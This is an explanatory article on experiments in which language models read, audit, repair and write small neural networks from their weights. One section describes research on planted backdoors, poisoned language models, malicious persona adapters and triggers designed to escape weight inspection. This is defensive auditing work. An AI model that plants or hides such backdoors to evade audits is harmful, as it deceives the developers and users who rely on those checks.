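Goedecke added a note to his article after readers objected on the forum Hacker News. One commenter disputed that his plots of the game networks were easy to recognise. Goedecke attributed this to unfamiliarity with toy games of this kind, which implies that the task takes some expertise. Another complained that he was not impressed enough. "I am very impressed!" he replied, but he said the result had changed little in what he already believed about models that can solve major problems in mathematics.

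## Can a model tell what a small network does from its numbers?

Takehi and colleagues tested whether Astra could tell from the weights alone, without tools, what seven small networks do. Four of the networks play games and three draw shapes. Astra identified all seven. Goedecke replied that the game networks are easy to recognise. Outsiders can check how far he is right because they know what was in the prompt and how the weights are laid out.

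### Four games on one board

The four games are Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, a 1981 Atari game about crossing a busy road. All four networks use the same 10 × 10 board, which has a border around an 8 × 8 field of play.

Maier points out that the prompt labels the five input channels by role: the agent (the player's own piece), moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. It then prints the weights, one line per input. Astra had no list of candidate games, but it named all four games correctly, with 99% confidence for Breakout.

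Each line in the first layer holds the 32 weights from one input to the 32 units of the next layer. The lines follow the board in reading order, with five lines for each square, one per channel. Counting from zero, input 435 is channel 0 (the player's piece) on square 87, which is in row 8 and column 7. Anyone who notices unusually large numbers on that line knows which kind of object and which square they concern.

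The large numbers are there because of how gradient descent works. The slope for the weight that leads from input i to unit j is

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = xᵢ · δⱼ

where xᵢ is the value of the input and δⱼ measures how the loss would change with that unit's total. If the player's piece never stands on a certain square, xᵢ is zero in every game. The slope is then zero too, and the 32 weights on that line keep their small random starting values. Where the piece often stands, PPO adjusts the weights again and again, and they usually grow. The first layer ends up as a record of where each kind of object appeared during training.

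In the Breakout network, the player's weights are large along the bottom row, and a piece that only slides along the bottom is probably a paddle. The reward targets fill the top rows, as bricks would, and the moving object between the paddle and the bricks must be the ball. Maier finds much the same reasoning in the MIT post's explanation. In Pong, the paddle's squares form a column on the right. Astra also drew a diagram of the Pac-Man maze from the weights. Eam and Skye (2026) used that diagram as the starting point for their own tests of Astra's visual reasoning in *What Did Astra See?*.

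Astra was using the numbers, because its accuracy fell to chance when Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights within each table. But it could have named the games from the first layer alone, without using the 1,221 weights that turn a board position into a move.

### Goedecke's heatmaps

Goedecke's three lines of Python load the first layer, sort it by square and channel, and replace each group of 32 weights with a single number for its size:

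s = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

This reduces 16,000 numbers to 500, which he draws as five coloured maps of the board for each game. He thinks a reader could name at least three of the games from these maps without captions, by looking at where the player is and where other objects move. In Pac-Man, for example, the moving objects trace the maze.

The maps omit the sign of each weight, because the weights are squared, and which unit each weight leads to, because the squares are added up. The network's choice of move depends on both. If the game is still recognisable from the maps, it can be named without knowing how the network plays, so a correct name is not evidence of that knowledge.

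Goedecke may still underestimate the task. He published the maps with the names of the games on them, and a picture tends to look obvious once you know the answer. In his article, he reports no test on people who had not seen the names. Astra also had to find the pattern in 500 lines of decimals, without a picture. It would hardly have needed exact sums, though, since a line of tiny values is easy to tell from a line of large ones.

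### Three networks that draw shapes

The diffusion models in the second experiment have 23,824 weights each. The last layer reveals the most about what a model does. It computes every pixel as a weighted sum of the hidden units, so the weights leading out of one unit form a small picture, which the unit adds to the output image, scaled by its activation. The prompt lists those weights on one line, pixel by pixel, so a reader has to split the line into rows of the right length and stack them to see the picture.

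Astra can identify ordinary images from their numbers. Eam and Skye encoded a jack of spades as a text file of raw colour values, without giving the picture's dimensions. Astra correctly guessed what the picture showed, even after they narrowed it from 100 pixels wide to 94.

Astra named all three shapes correctly, but it drew them as outlines, whereas the networks produce filled shapes. Neighbouring weights probably differ most along the edge of a shape, and Astra seems to have picked up that contrast without working out the sum of the units' pictures, which is what the network draws. The score of three out of three doesn't reflect this mistake, because "circle" is the right answer for both an outlined and a filled circle.

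*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and three newly trained networks of 28,000 weights. In 11 of 21 runs, Claude answered that the network drew handwritten digits. Digits are a standard subject for tiny image models, and Kundu concludes that Claude was guessing from what such networks usually draw.

### The same prompts on a laptop

Willison sent the Breakout prompt to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It answered correctly after 9 minutes 41 seconds and 19,493 tokens of reasoning. He then tried Qwen 3.8 27B, a 17-gigabyte model that runs on his laptop. It named three games correctly, taking about an hour each, and was still working on Freeway when he published. He expected it to do worse on Freeway because that game is less of a classic.

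The result closest to the missing one comes from Goworek and colleagues, who ran the same model 33 times on each of the four networks.

| Game | Time on Willison's laptop | Qwen's stated confidence | Right answers in the 33 later runs | Most common wrong answer in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 46 minutes | 72% | 14 | 6 |
| Pong | 65 minutes | 75% | 9 | 10 |
| Breakout | 52 minutes | 88% | 15 | 7 |
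| Freeway | Unfinished | None | 12 | 11 |

Over all four games, Qwen was right in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled, so it does get some information from the weights. For Freeway, though, it gave the right answer barely more often than its most common wrong answer, and for Pong slightly less often. At these rates, someone who tried Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout once each would get three correct answers about one time in 19. Willison may have been lucky, or his settings may have suited the model better. Qwen's stated confidence is also a poor guide to its accuracy. It gave 75% confidence for Pong, which it got right in only 27% of the later runs.

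Qwen's reasoning is public, unlike Astra's. Willison fairly describes the traces as "almost incomprehensible", but the sample he prints shows the model applying the first-layer method slowly by hand. It converts line numbers into board squares, picks out input 435 as a large one in the player's channel, and looks for others near row 8.

### What happens without labels

The game networks are unusually easy to read because their channels are labelled and the board is fixed. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Nazmus Sakib Ahmed of BRAC University in Dhaka used networks without either feature to test whether a model reasons about weights or recognises familiar patterns. Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights on five public image datasets, then gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as text, with no tools and no class names. The prompt described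 the input only as the red, green and blue values of a 32 × 32 image.

The early layers of these convolutional networks consist of small filters, three pixels by three, that slide across the whole image. Someone reading a first-layer filter can work out which colours and edges it responds to, but the filter has the same weights at every position, so the layer contains no map of where things appear.

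| What the network had learned to classify | Claude's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos of vehicles and animals) | CIFAR-10, in both runs | 90%, 92% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs renumbered | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights shuffled | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | MNIST (handwritten digits), in both runs | 80%, 85% |
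| Cats and dogs | CIFAKE (real and AI-made images) once, cats and dogs once | 30%, 35% |
| Fast food | CIFAR-10, in all three runs | 45%, 50%, 60% |
| SAT-6 (satellite images) | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

Claude had good evidence for naming CIFAR-10, one of the best-known collections in machine learning. It found a group of hidden units whose weights have one sign for outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and the opposite sign for the other six. In the standard order of CIFAR-10's classes, those four outputs are vehicles and the other six are animals.

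Ahmed then renumbered the outputs to check whether Claude had worked out these meanings from the weights or remembered the order. This moved the vehicles to 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing the network's accuracy. Claude found the split in its new place, which it could only have done by reading the numbers. But it said the groups matched the standard order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For example, it took automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. A reader who had traced features such as wheels or legs from the first filters to the outputs would not have needed the order.

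Claude made a similar mistake with the satellite network, although that network classifies 99.57% of its test images correctly. Claude correctly identified a feature that responds to dark green and favours output 4. Output 4 stands for trees, but Claude called it "frog".

Claude's arithmetic was much better than its interpretations. It worked out that one of the satellite networks had stopped training after only three updates, using averages stored in the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. Each average starts at 1 and by default keeps nine-tenths of its old value at each update. After three updates, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value is left, and many of the stored figures were close to 0.729.

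For the Japanese characters, Claude correctly concluded that the images were grey, although the prompt had described them as colour. It reasoned that in a greyscale image the red, green and blue inputs are identical, so their weights receive identical slopes and the differences between them never grow. The training software, PyTorch, draws this layer's starting weights from between −0.192 and 0.192, so two of them can differ by at most 0.385. Claude found no larger gap. This evidence was not enough, however, because Ahmed found that the gaps also stayed below that limit in two networks trained on colour photos of food.

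Ahmed concludes that Claude's reading is better described as "local arithmetic plus dataset priors" than as following signals through the network. The priors are what Claude expects from having read about famous datasets. The results fit that description but don't rule out some understanding of the weights. Claude described one network as a classifier of colour photos and another of the same shape as a classifier of grey pen strokes. Only the weights differed, so Claude was doing more than matching the number of inputs and outputs to a familiar name.

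There is also reason for caution because Ahmed ran most conditions once, and the question in the renumbering test invited Claude to name a well-known dataset. The tests lacked the labels that the MIT experiment had, but they also used a different model, type of network and subject, so they can't show how much the labels helped Astra.

The networks' size is another problem. Following a single image through the most common of Ahmed's networks takes about 2.9 million multiplications, far more than any model could write out in one reply. Claude had to take shortcuts, and it reported that it had sampled the middle layers, in one case using only 10 to 18 of 78 hidden units. Its failures therefore don't show what it could do with a network small enough to follow.

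Claude went wrong mainly when the right answer was less famous than a wrong one. This points to a weakness in the choice of games at MIT. Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man are among the most famous video games, so a model that tends to answer with familiar names would do well on them anyway.

Kundu's game-playing networks also have no labels or board. They receive the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, in which one byte may hold the paddle's position and another the score. All have the same 18 possible moves. Claude Opus 5.5 named three of the four games, in 14 of 20 attempts. It also recognised all ten untrained networks that Kundu included as a check.

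A model can therefore manage without labels, at least sometimes. But researchers have published lists of which byte holds what in each Atari game, and Kundu notes that a model could also use these to find the answer. If it remembers the lists, it can look for the bytes with the largest weights and see which game they fit. It would then be using the input layer and its memory, much as Astra could with the board.

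### Reading past the outer layers

All the correct answers in these tests could have come from the outer layers of a network, where each row or column of weights corresponds to something outside the network, such as a square, a pixel, a byte or a class. In the middle layers, weights connect unnamed units to each other. Goworek and colleagues also concluded that models mostly read the input layer, after Astra recovered the layout of three new games but largely missed how they worked.

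The difference matters when predicting how a network will behave. If someone swapped the output weights for "left" and "right" in the Breakout network, the paddle would move away from the ball. But the first layer and Goedecke's heatmaps would stay the same, and "Breakout" would still be the right answer to the MIT group's question.

Ahmed proposes a more direct test: giving the model the weights and one input, and asking it for the network's exact outputs. The MIT game networks would suit this well. If an occupied square counts as 1 and an empty one as 0, a board with ten objects requires adding ten lines of 32 numbers, then doing 1,184 multiplications in the two later layers. This is tedious but within reach for a reasoning model, given that Qwen used 43,506 tokens on Pac-Man alone. A correct result would show that the model can follow the numbers through every layer, but the model would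 still have to explain why the network picks one move over another.

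## Can it find out what a language model has learned?

Developers mostly judge a language model by running it on test questions and reading its answers. Tests can easily miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, because testers may not think to type the trigger. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) points to cryptographic backdoors that no feasible amount of testing can set off. An AI that could find unwanted traits in the weights would give developers a check that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests. Goworek and colleagues note that "auditing without evaluation" was the first application the MIT group proposed.

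### Three models without their outer layers

Astra could have identified the game and picture networks from their outer layers alone. The MIT group therefore removed the outer layers, which convert characters to vectors and back, from its three small transformers. These models predict text one character at a time. One was trained on Python code, one on English and one on romanised Japanese (written in the Latin alphabet). Without the outer layers, nothing in the file links a number to a letter. Astra could only analyse the rest of the file in Python.

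Astra named the right language in all six attempts, which covered three networks. Random guessing among three languages would get all three networks right one time in 27, and repeated attempts on the same networks add less evidence than attempts on new ones. Astra's stated confidence was 0.48 to 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a random guess, so it had some evidence but by its own estimate was nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

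### Heads that copy

Astra also had to find the attention heads that copy earlier text, and this is the stronger result. Each attention layer contains several heads that work side by side. A head uses two tables of weights to decide how much attention aᵢⱼ the character at position i pays to the one at position j. Two further tables, W_V and W_O, determine what the head passes on. If xⱼ is the vector at position j, the head adds this to the vector at position i:

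Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

In a copying head, the product W_O W_V turns a character's vector into one that makes the same character more likely to come next. Copying helps whenever a name or a variable recurs.

Elhage and colleagues published a way to recognise such heads from weights in 2021. With the complete model, a researcher multiplies the input table E, the head's two tables and the output table U:

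C = U W_O W_V E

Each entry of C gives the effect of attending to one character on the probability of another. Large positive numbers on the diagonal mean that the head promotes whatever it attends to. The eigenvalues λ of C condense the table into a single score, Σλ / Σ|λ|, which is close to 1 for a copying head. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. A positive one here means that a combination of characters promotes itself.)

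Astra had neither E nor U, so it could only multiply the tables between them. The eigenvalues of W_O W_V are still informative if the input and output layers use roughly the same direction for each character.

Maier reports that the heads Astra picked exactly matched the measured ones in all three models. An exact match is unlikely by chance. If a model had 24 heads and three of them copied, for example, a random choice of three would be right one time in 2,024. These heads are also in the middle of the network, which the tests on games and pictures did not reach.

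The calculation is short, and any programmer with the formula could run it. Astra chose the formula, which the MIT authors say they "never mentioned to Astra". The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called Astra "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research", which seems about right. But this ability may not extend to most of the traits an auditor would worry about, because researchers have no such formula for them.

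### A flattering model and its twin

Sycophancy is one of those traits. Given only the weights of two Gemma 3 270M models, Astra failed all four times to identify the sycophantic one.

Astra was right about all three pairs once it could see attention patterns for texts it chose. Honnibal notes that it never saw the models' answers. Random guessing would get all three right with probability (1/2)³, or one in eight. If Astra had been tested on two more pairs and got both right, that probability would have fallen to one in 32.

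Because Astra was now running the models, even a convincing score would not have shown that it could audit them from their weights alone. It also knew which trait to look for, so it could choose texts in which a user states an opinion. That approach does not help find a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

Human researchers have found one way to locate sycophancy in weights, but they need extra training to do it. *steering language models with weight arithmetic* describes training one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₊ and W₋ for those of the two copies, the behaviour's direction is the difference between the two changes:

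d = (W₊ − W₀) − (W₋ − W₀)

Adding or subtracting d makes a model more or less sycophantic. There is preliminary evidence that such directions can also reveal a worrying trait as it emerges during training, before anyone has found an input that provokes it. Astra had no examples to calculate a direction from, and the rules against training loops prevented it from making examples.

### Looking for planted behaviour

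Goworek and colleagues set Astra a harder version of the task later in November. It could read and write files but had no Python, and the files contained the weights of language models as plain text. The main test used two models with 190 million weights each, built to the open Olmo 3 design. One had been poisoned so that it wrote gibberish whenever its input contained a particular keyword. Astra knew that one of the two was poisoned and had to pick it.

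The team also trained adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Two gave it harmless personas, such as a depressed and reluctant helper, and two made it lie or run a scam. Another test paired a harmless adapter with one that contained a hidden backdoor.

| What Astra had to pick out | Astra | Qwen 3.8 27B, finished runs | How often guessing would match Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 | 1 time in 1,024 |
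| Model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 | 1 time in 6 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 | 1 time in 100 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | No better than chance | 3 times in 4 |

The odds in the last column are calculated as if every run were independent, but the runs in each row reused the same few models. With only four persona adapters, a single accidental difference between the harmless and the malicious ones could have produced many of the 23 correct answers.

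Astra never found a trigger or described what a malicious model did. Its explanation for the ten perfect answers was also wrong. Some rarely used tokens had trained input vectors in the poisoned model but still looked freshly initialised in the clean one, and Astra took these tokens for the trigger. Their vectors had been trained because the gibberish drew on the whole vocabulary, including tokens that ordinary text hardly ever contains. Astra had again detected what reached the input layer during training.

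There was no such clue in the model poisoned at the end. It was the clean model with a little more training, which had made small changes to all the weights. In most of its answers, Astra pointed to the token that ends a text and wrongly concluded that somebody had trained the model to stop early. Poisoning at the end is the more realistic case for a company that downloads a model somebody else has modified.

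Fatih Bulut published two posts on similar audits, *Sparks of weight-space auditing*, on 5 and 10 November. Goworek and colleagues write that the agents in those posts succeeded at comparable tasks, but either on much smaller networks or with Python.

### When nothing may be wrong

In all these tests Astra had to pick the bad model from a pair. A real auditor often has only one model, which may be fine. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) included healthy networks for this reason. Its targets were far simpler than language models. Each had 433 weights in its main version and decided whether a radiotherapy planning request should go to a physicist, according to four written rules. Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights but no tools.

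Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty networks but did much worse on the five healthy ones. It cleared two without being pressed for an answer and a third only tentatively, wrongly reported a fault in the fourth, and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Claude's safety filter interrupted most of these audits, so the result may understate its ability, but an auditor this unreliable on healthy networks is of little use for approving them.

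Most of the faults were visible in single units. In three networks, for instance, Nusrat and Nusrat had shifted a limit on the radiation dose to the spinal cord by 3 gray (Gy). A first-layer unit that compares the lowest achievable dose, F, with the requested limit, L, computes roughly w(F − L)/10 + b and switches on when this is positive, that is, when

F − L > −10b/w

It should switch on as soon as F exceeds L. In the faulty networks it switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 Gy, and Claude found the shift by working out this value. The researchers could also find the shift with a simple statistic once they knew what kind of fault to look for. Claude's main advantage was that it didn't need to know this.

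Ordinary testing was still much faster than reading the weights. A program that compared all 21 networks' decisions with the rules separated the faulty from the healthy in 0.4 seconds. This somewhat understates the value of reading weights, because nobody can write down the correct behaviour of a language model as four rules. Hidden triggers are a better test of whether reading weights can find what ordinary testing cannot, and Claude found only one of three. Nusrat and Nusrat also cite work on triggers designed so that no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal them. A clean audit of the weights therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe, any more than clean test answers do.

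### A model trained to read weights

A month before the MIT post, Kabra and colleagues at Oxford had trained a language model specifically to read other models' weights. Their reader, based on Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights, receives the weights of a tiny transformer in a form it has learned to process, along with a question such as whether the network has dead neurons. They trained it only on networks with harmless oddities, then tested it on networks with backdoors.

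They measured its success as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The reader scored 0.93 on a standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture that included some designed to evade detection. A hand-made statistic beat the reader on the standard kind within that mixture, 0.927 to 0.889, but scored only 0.445 on fainter backdoors, where the reader scored 0.774. Here too, the language model's advantage was that it could handle different faults.

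The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. The reader caught 94% of the standard backdoors but also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have one. The networks tested had about 2,000 weights each, and Kabra and colleagues write that feeding in full weight tables becomes too expensive beyond a few million.

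### How readable are language models?

Whether auditors can ever do better depends partly on how trained networks store what they learn. For years, many interpretability researchers believed that networks save space by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which is called superposition. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread such examples and could study neurons directly. He estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. The following month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

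This is encouraging for auditors, but much of the evidence comes from watching neurons while a model processes text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a further problem for someone who reads only the weights. Two parts of a network can be connected by a large weight but never be active together on real text, so the weight suggests a function that doesn't exist. Running the model exposes this quickly, but Astra could not check for it when it looked for sycophancy in the weights alone.

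The number of neurons to examine is also growing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked this in 23 models by measuring how many neurons each could lose with almost no change in its predictions. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number that had to stay rose about twentyfold.

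The most practical methods start by comparing the model with its version from before the last round of training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap match each neuron of a modified model with the same neuron in the original, and find that this helps an auditor discover planted behaviours such as backdoors. They let a Claude agent choose some of the neurons they study, using descriptions and example texts. *Watch the Weights* (2025) analysed the commercial models OLMo, Llama and Qwen without having a language model read the weights. It uncovered what their makers had focused on in fine-tuning, including marketing strategies and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

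## Repairing and writing small networks

A model can give the right answer about a network for the wrong reason. The networks it repairs or writes are easier to judge, because a tester can run them and count how often they succeed. Takehi and colleagues tested Astra this way on a car-driving network, three game players and a Go player.

### The car that needed a run-up

The car drives in Kinetix, a physics simulator, and has to get past a ramp and over a red strip to reach a blue box. The PPO-trained network drove the car into the ramp, where it stalled. In a single reply, Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights, or about 6,000 numbers. The original network had failed in all 256 test drives, and the edited one succeeded in all 1,024. The true success rate on this one course was therefore very probably below 1.2% before the edit and above 99.7% after it.

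Kundu describes the edit as a separate path through a few units in each layer. The car now backs up and takes the jump. After the car clears the ramp, the new path switches off and the trained network controls it for the rest of the way.

A path like this can override a trained network because each output is a sum. As a simplified example, suppose the network scores "forward" and "reverse" and picks the higher, and the trained units give them 4 and 1. If the new path adds 100 to "reverse", the car reverses. When the path outputs zero, the scores are 4 and 1 again, and the old behaviour returns. Taking over even a few units means resetting the weights that lead into and out of them, which probably explains why such a small circuit needed thousands of changes.

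Astra therefore didn't have to find the mistake in the trained weights. The edit required knowing that a jump needs a run-up, what the inputs mean, and how large a signal would override the old units. Only the signal size clearly requires looking at the weights. The MIT group ran no control in which Astra had the scene description and the recording but scrambled weights, so it is unknown how much reading the weights contributed.

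Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 a similar problem called MountainCar, a standard exercise. The car's engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Kundu trained a network that only pushed right and never reached the flag at the top. Claude made five independent repairs, each in one reply, and each raised the success rate from zero to at least 99.9%.

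All five used the same device. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the car's velocity v is never more than 0.07 in either direction. A unit that computes

tanh(1000 · v)

is therefore almost exactly 1 when the car is moving right and −1 when it is moving left, even at a speed of 0.005. Claude connected this unit to the outputs so that the car always pushes in the direction it is already going, which is the textbook solution. The smallest repair changed 1.5% of the weights and overpowered the old units, much as Astra's did. The other four disconnected them.

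Claude went further with a lunar lander that hovered until time ran out. It remembered the hand-written landing rule that comes with the simulator and rebuilt it inside the network. The best of these edits landed between the flags in 85.6% of test flights, compared with 80.3% for the rule itself. Kundu calls all ten edits "grafted controllers" and says Claude never needed to discover a strategy in the weights. That seems right and probably applies to the car too, though Astra left more of the trained network in use than Claude usually did.

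Adding a missing manoeuvre is easier than adjusting a skill that the network uses all the time. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026), a 253-weight network that steers a tractor had to be adapted to a slower steering mechanism. Slow steering affects the whole drive, so adding one manoeuvre would not help. When Claude Fable could not test its repairs, they succeeded only occasionally. Given 25 simulated evaluations, Fable and Astra each produced a working controller, one by editing the trained network and the other by replacing it. The car's perfect score after one untested reply may therefore be due as much to the type of fault as to Astra's ability.

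### How a rule becomes weights

The same technique can write a whole network, with no old units to override. In a simplified Breakout player, for example, the board's columns are numbered from 0 to 9, and each input is 1 if its square is occupied and 0 if not. The network should move the paddle left when the ball is to the left of the paddle.

Take one unit in the first layer. Give every ball input in column c the weight −100c, and every paddle input in column c the weight +100c. Only one ball square and one paddle square are occupied, so the weighted sum is 100 times the paddle's column p minus 100 times the ball's column b. Add a constant of −50 and replace negative results with zero:

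L = max(0, 100(p − b) − 50)

Unit L is active exactly when the ball is left of the paddle. With the paddle in column 6, for example, L is 250 when the ball is in column 3 and zero when the ball is in column 6 or further right. A second unit, R, has the opposite signs on its weights and detects a ball to the right of the paddle.

The output layer then needs three numbers: a weight of 1 from L to the score for "left", a weight of 1 from R to the score for "right", and a constant score of 25 for "stay". If the ball is one column to the left, "left" scores 50 and wins. If the ball is directly above the paddle, both units are off and "stay" wins. The whole player has about 200 non-zero weights, while in Python it would be a few lines that compare two numbers.

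This player follows the ball but will sometimes arrive too late. A better one works out where the ball will come down. The board also shows the ball's trail, so a unit can tell which way it is moving. Suppose the ball is in column 7, five rows above the paddle, and moves one column to the right for every row it falls. Without a wall it would land in column x = 12. If it turns back at column 9, the landing column is

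x − 2 · max(0, x − 9)

which gives 6. The max term is another unit that stays off until the ball's path crosses the wall. Bouncing therefore costs one extra unit for each wall.

Astra's Breakout network follows this kind of plan. Goworek and colleagues found that 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and that it uses six of the 32 units in the first layer. Two of the six track the ball's direction, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing. The second layer moves the paddle there. Its incoming weights range from the hundreds to 1,000, so its units behave as on/off switches. Nothing in the network is connected to the bricks, because the ball will hit them anyway if the paddle never misses it.

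For CartPole, an exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, Kundu reports that Claude set only six numbers out of 4,610. One unit computes a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn, and the sign of the sum determines which way to push. All three of Claude's networks got the maximum score of 500.

### Three game players

For the MinAtar games, Astra received each game's rules and source code, along with a network whose weights were all zero, and replied with finished weights. In Asterix, the player collects treasure and avoids enemies. In Seaquest, a submarine has to shoot enemies, rescue divers and surface for air.

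| Game | Astra's network | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps | Astra in the Turing Institute's reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 | 514, 550 and 307 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 | 66 on average |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 | 26 |

The MIT post's summary compares Astra with PPO after 100 million steps, when Astra leads in all three games. After 500 million steps, PPO is slightly ahead in Asterix and well ahead in Seaquest. Breakout has the simplest good strategy of the three. Seaquest requires weighing several goals against each other, which a short set of rules is more likely to get wrong.

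The Breakout score is about 20 times the PPO score, but Breakout is an easy game and PPO was probably poorly set up. Goworek and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kong, Wu and Zhang in which a tuned PPO scored 679 on MinAtar Breakout. That paper's setup may not be identical, but 679 is higher than any score Astra has achieved. The factor of 20 is therefore not a reliable measure of how written networks compare with well-trained ones.

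The reruns also show how much results can vary between attempts. Astra wrote three Breakout networks from the same instructions, and one scored little more than half as much as the best. On Seaquest, the Turing Institute's result was half the MIT group's.

Astra could conceivably have remembered a finished network from its training data. To check, the Turing team altered Breakout in two ways, by swapping left and right and by turning the board upside down. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 on the swapped version and 0.0 on the upside-down one. Astra's new networks averaged 515 on both, so it must have worked from the rules it received.

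### Testing the charge that this is compiling

Maier argues that Astra designed a program and then compiled it into weights, and that the MIT group should have tested the same heuristic as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues tested both parts of this argument.

If the network is a compiled program, someone should be able to recover a program from its weights. The team gave Astra's Breakout weights to two agents, a fresh copy of Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, along with the game's rules and source code. Neither agent could run the network or simulate the game. Each wrote a Python program, Astra in about four minutes and Claude in about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tried. Over 1,000 games, they scored 502.9 on average, the same as the network.

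The agents could also do this when they knew nothing about the game. They succeeded with weak networks too, including an older model's network that scored 1 point, and their programs reproduced that network's mistakes. These networks are readable because a model wrote down an explicit plan, good or bad, and used a few large weights for each step.

This answers one version of the missing comparison. The same heuristic written in ordinary code makes the same moves as the network, so it plays exactly as well.

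In another version, the Turing team used the same prompt but requested a Python program, to measure how well models play when they can write their strategy as code from the start. Every model the team tested did better with programs than with networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, while its networks scored about 31. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same month, wrote an Asterix program that scored 301 and networks that scored about 15. These models clearly knew how to play, but they couldn't express that knowledge in weights. Astra came two months later, and its networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs.

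Each program had only one run, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gaps for the July models are too wide to be due to chance. These gaps support the team's conclusion that the new ability is translating programs into weights, and that it appeared about a generation after the ability to write the programs.

Weights are a harder format than code for two reasons. A program can name the ball's column once and reuse it, whereas every unit in a network that needs the column has to recover it from a hundred separate inputs. A network with two hidden layers also has only two rounds of calculation before it must choose, while a program can loop as many times as needed. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from the size of the network, and even a perfect translator would not remove that part.

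Maier's description is therefore correct, but it need not be a criticism. Compilers such as Tracr need a program written in a special language, whereas Astra started from a game's rules, chose the strategy itself and had to get thousands of numbers right without testing them. Asking for the program is still the better choice for someone who only wants a good Breakout player.

A network can be more useful than a program if someone plans to train it further. Oksanen found that the tractor controllers written by language models were a good starting point for gradient descent. In a very sparse network, however, all the weights into and out of a unit may be zero. The unit then outputs zero and passes no signal on, so the gradients for those weights are also zero and gradient descent will never bring the unit into use. Anyone who wanted to train Astra's Breakout network would first have to give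 small random weights to any units Astra had left empty.

### A Go player with practice games

Go is a harder test, because nobody knows a short rule for playing it well. The MIT group used the small 9 × 9 board. Astra's network has 243 inputs (three for each of the 81 points), six hidden layers of 512 units, and 82 outputs (one for each point and one for passing). That comes to 1,480,274 weights, too many to write out in a reply, so Astra wrote Python code to set them.

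Maier reports that the network tracks liberties, groups in atari and eyes. A liberty is an empty point next to a group of stones. A group with no liberties is captured, and a group with only one is in atari. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds, and a group with two eyes is safe.

Such ideas can also become units. Suppose a lone enemy stone sits in the middle of the board with a friendly stone on three sides. Let e be 1 if the enemy stone is there, m₁, m₂ and m₃ be 1 for the three friendly stones, and g be 1 if a second enemy stone fills the fourth side. The unit

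max(0, e + m₁ + m₂ + m₃ − g − 3)

is 1 only if a move on the fourth side would capture the stone, and it can raise the score for that move. Covering all four directions at each of the 49 points away from the edge takes 196 units. Larger groups are more difficult, because information about a distant liberty has to pass from stone to stone, and each layer can carry it only so far.

One forward pass in this experiment was a batch of 128 practice games. The table gives the share of games that Astra's networks won.

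| Opponent | Astra with no practice games | Astra with 50 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Two small PPO networks | 54–55% | 81–84% |
| PPO network of the same size as Astra's | 26–43% | 70–79% |

Without practice, Astra's network was barely better than the small opponents and clearly worse than the large one. With 50 batches of practice, or 6,400 games, Astra produced a network that beat all three. The large PPO network had trained on 20.5 million games, more than 3,000 times as many.

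Each rate against a small network comes from 2,000 games, so chance in the games accounts for only a couple of percentage points. But the group produced only one network for each budget, so Astra may simply have had a better idea on the run with 50 batches. Repeatedly playing, finding a weakness and changing the weights could plausibly explain the improvement, but proving it would take several runs at each budget.

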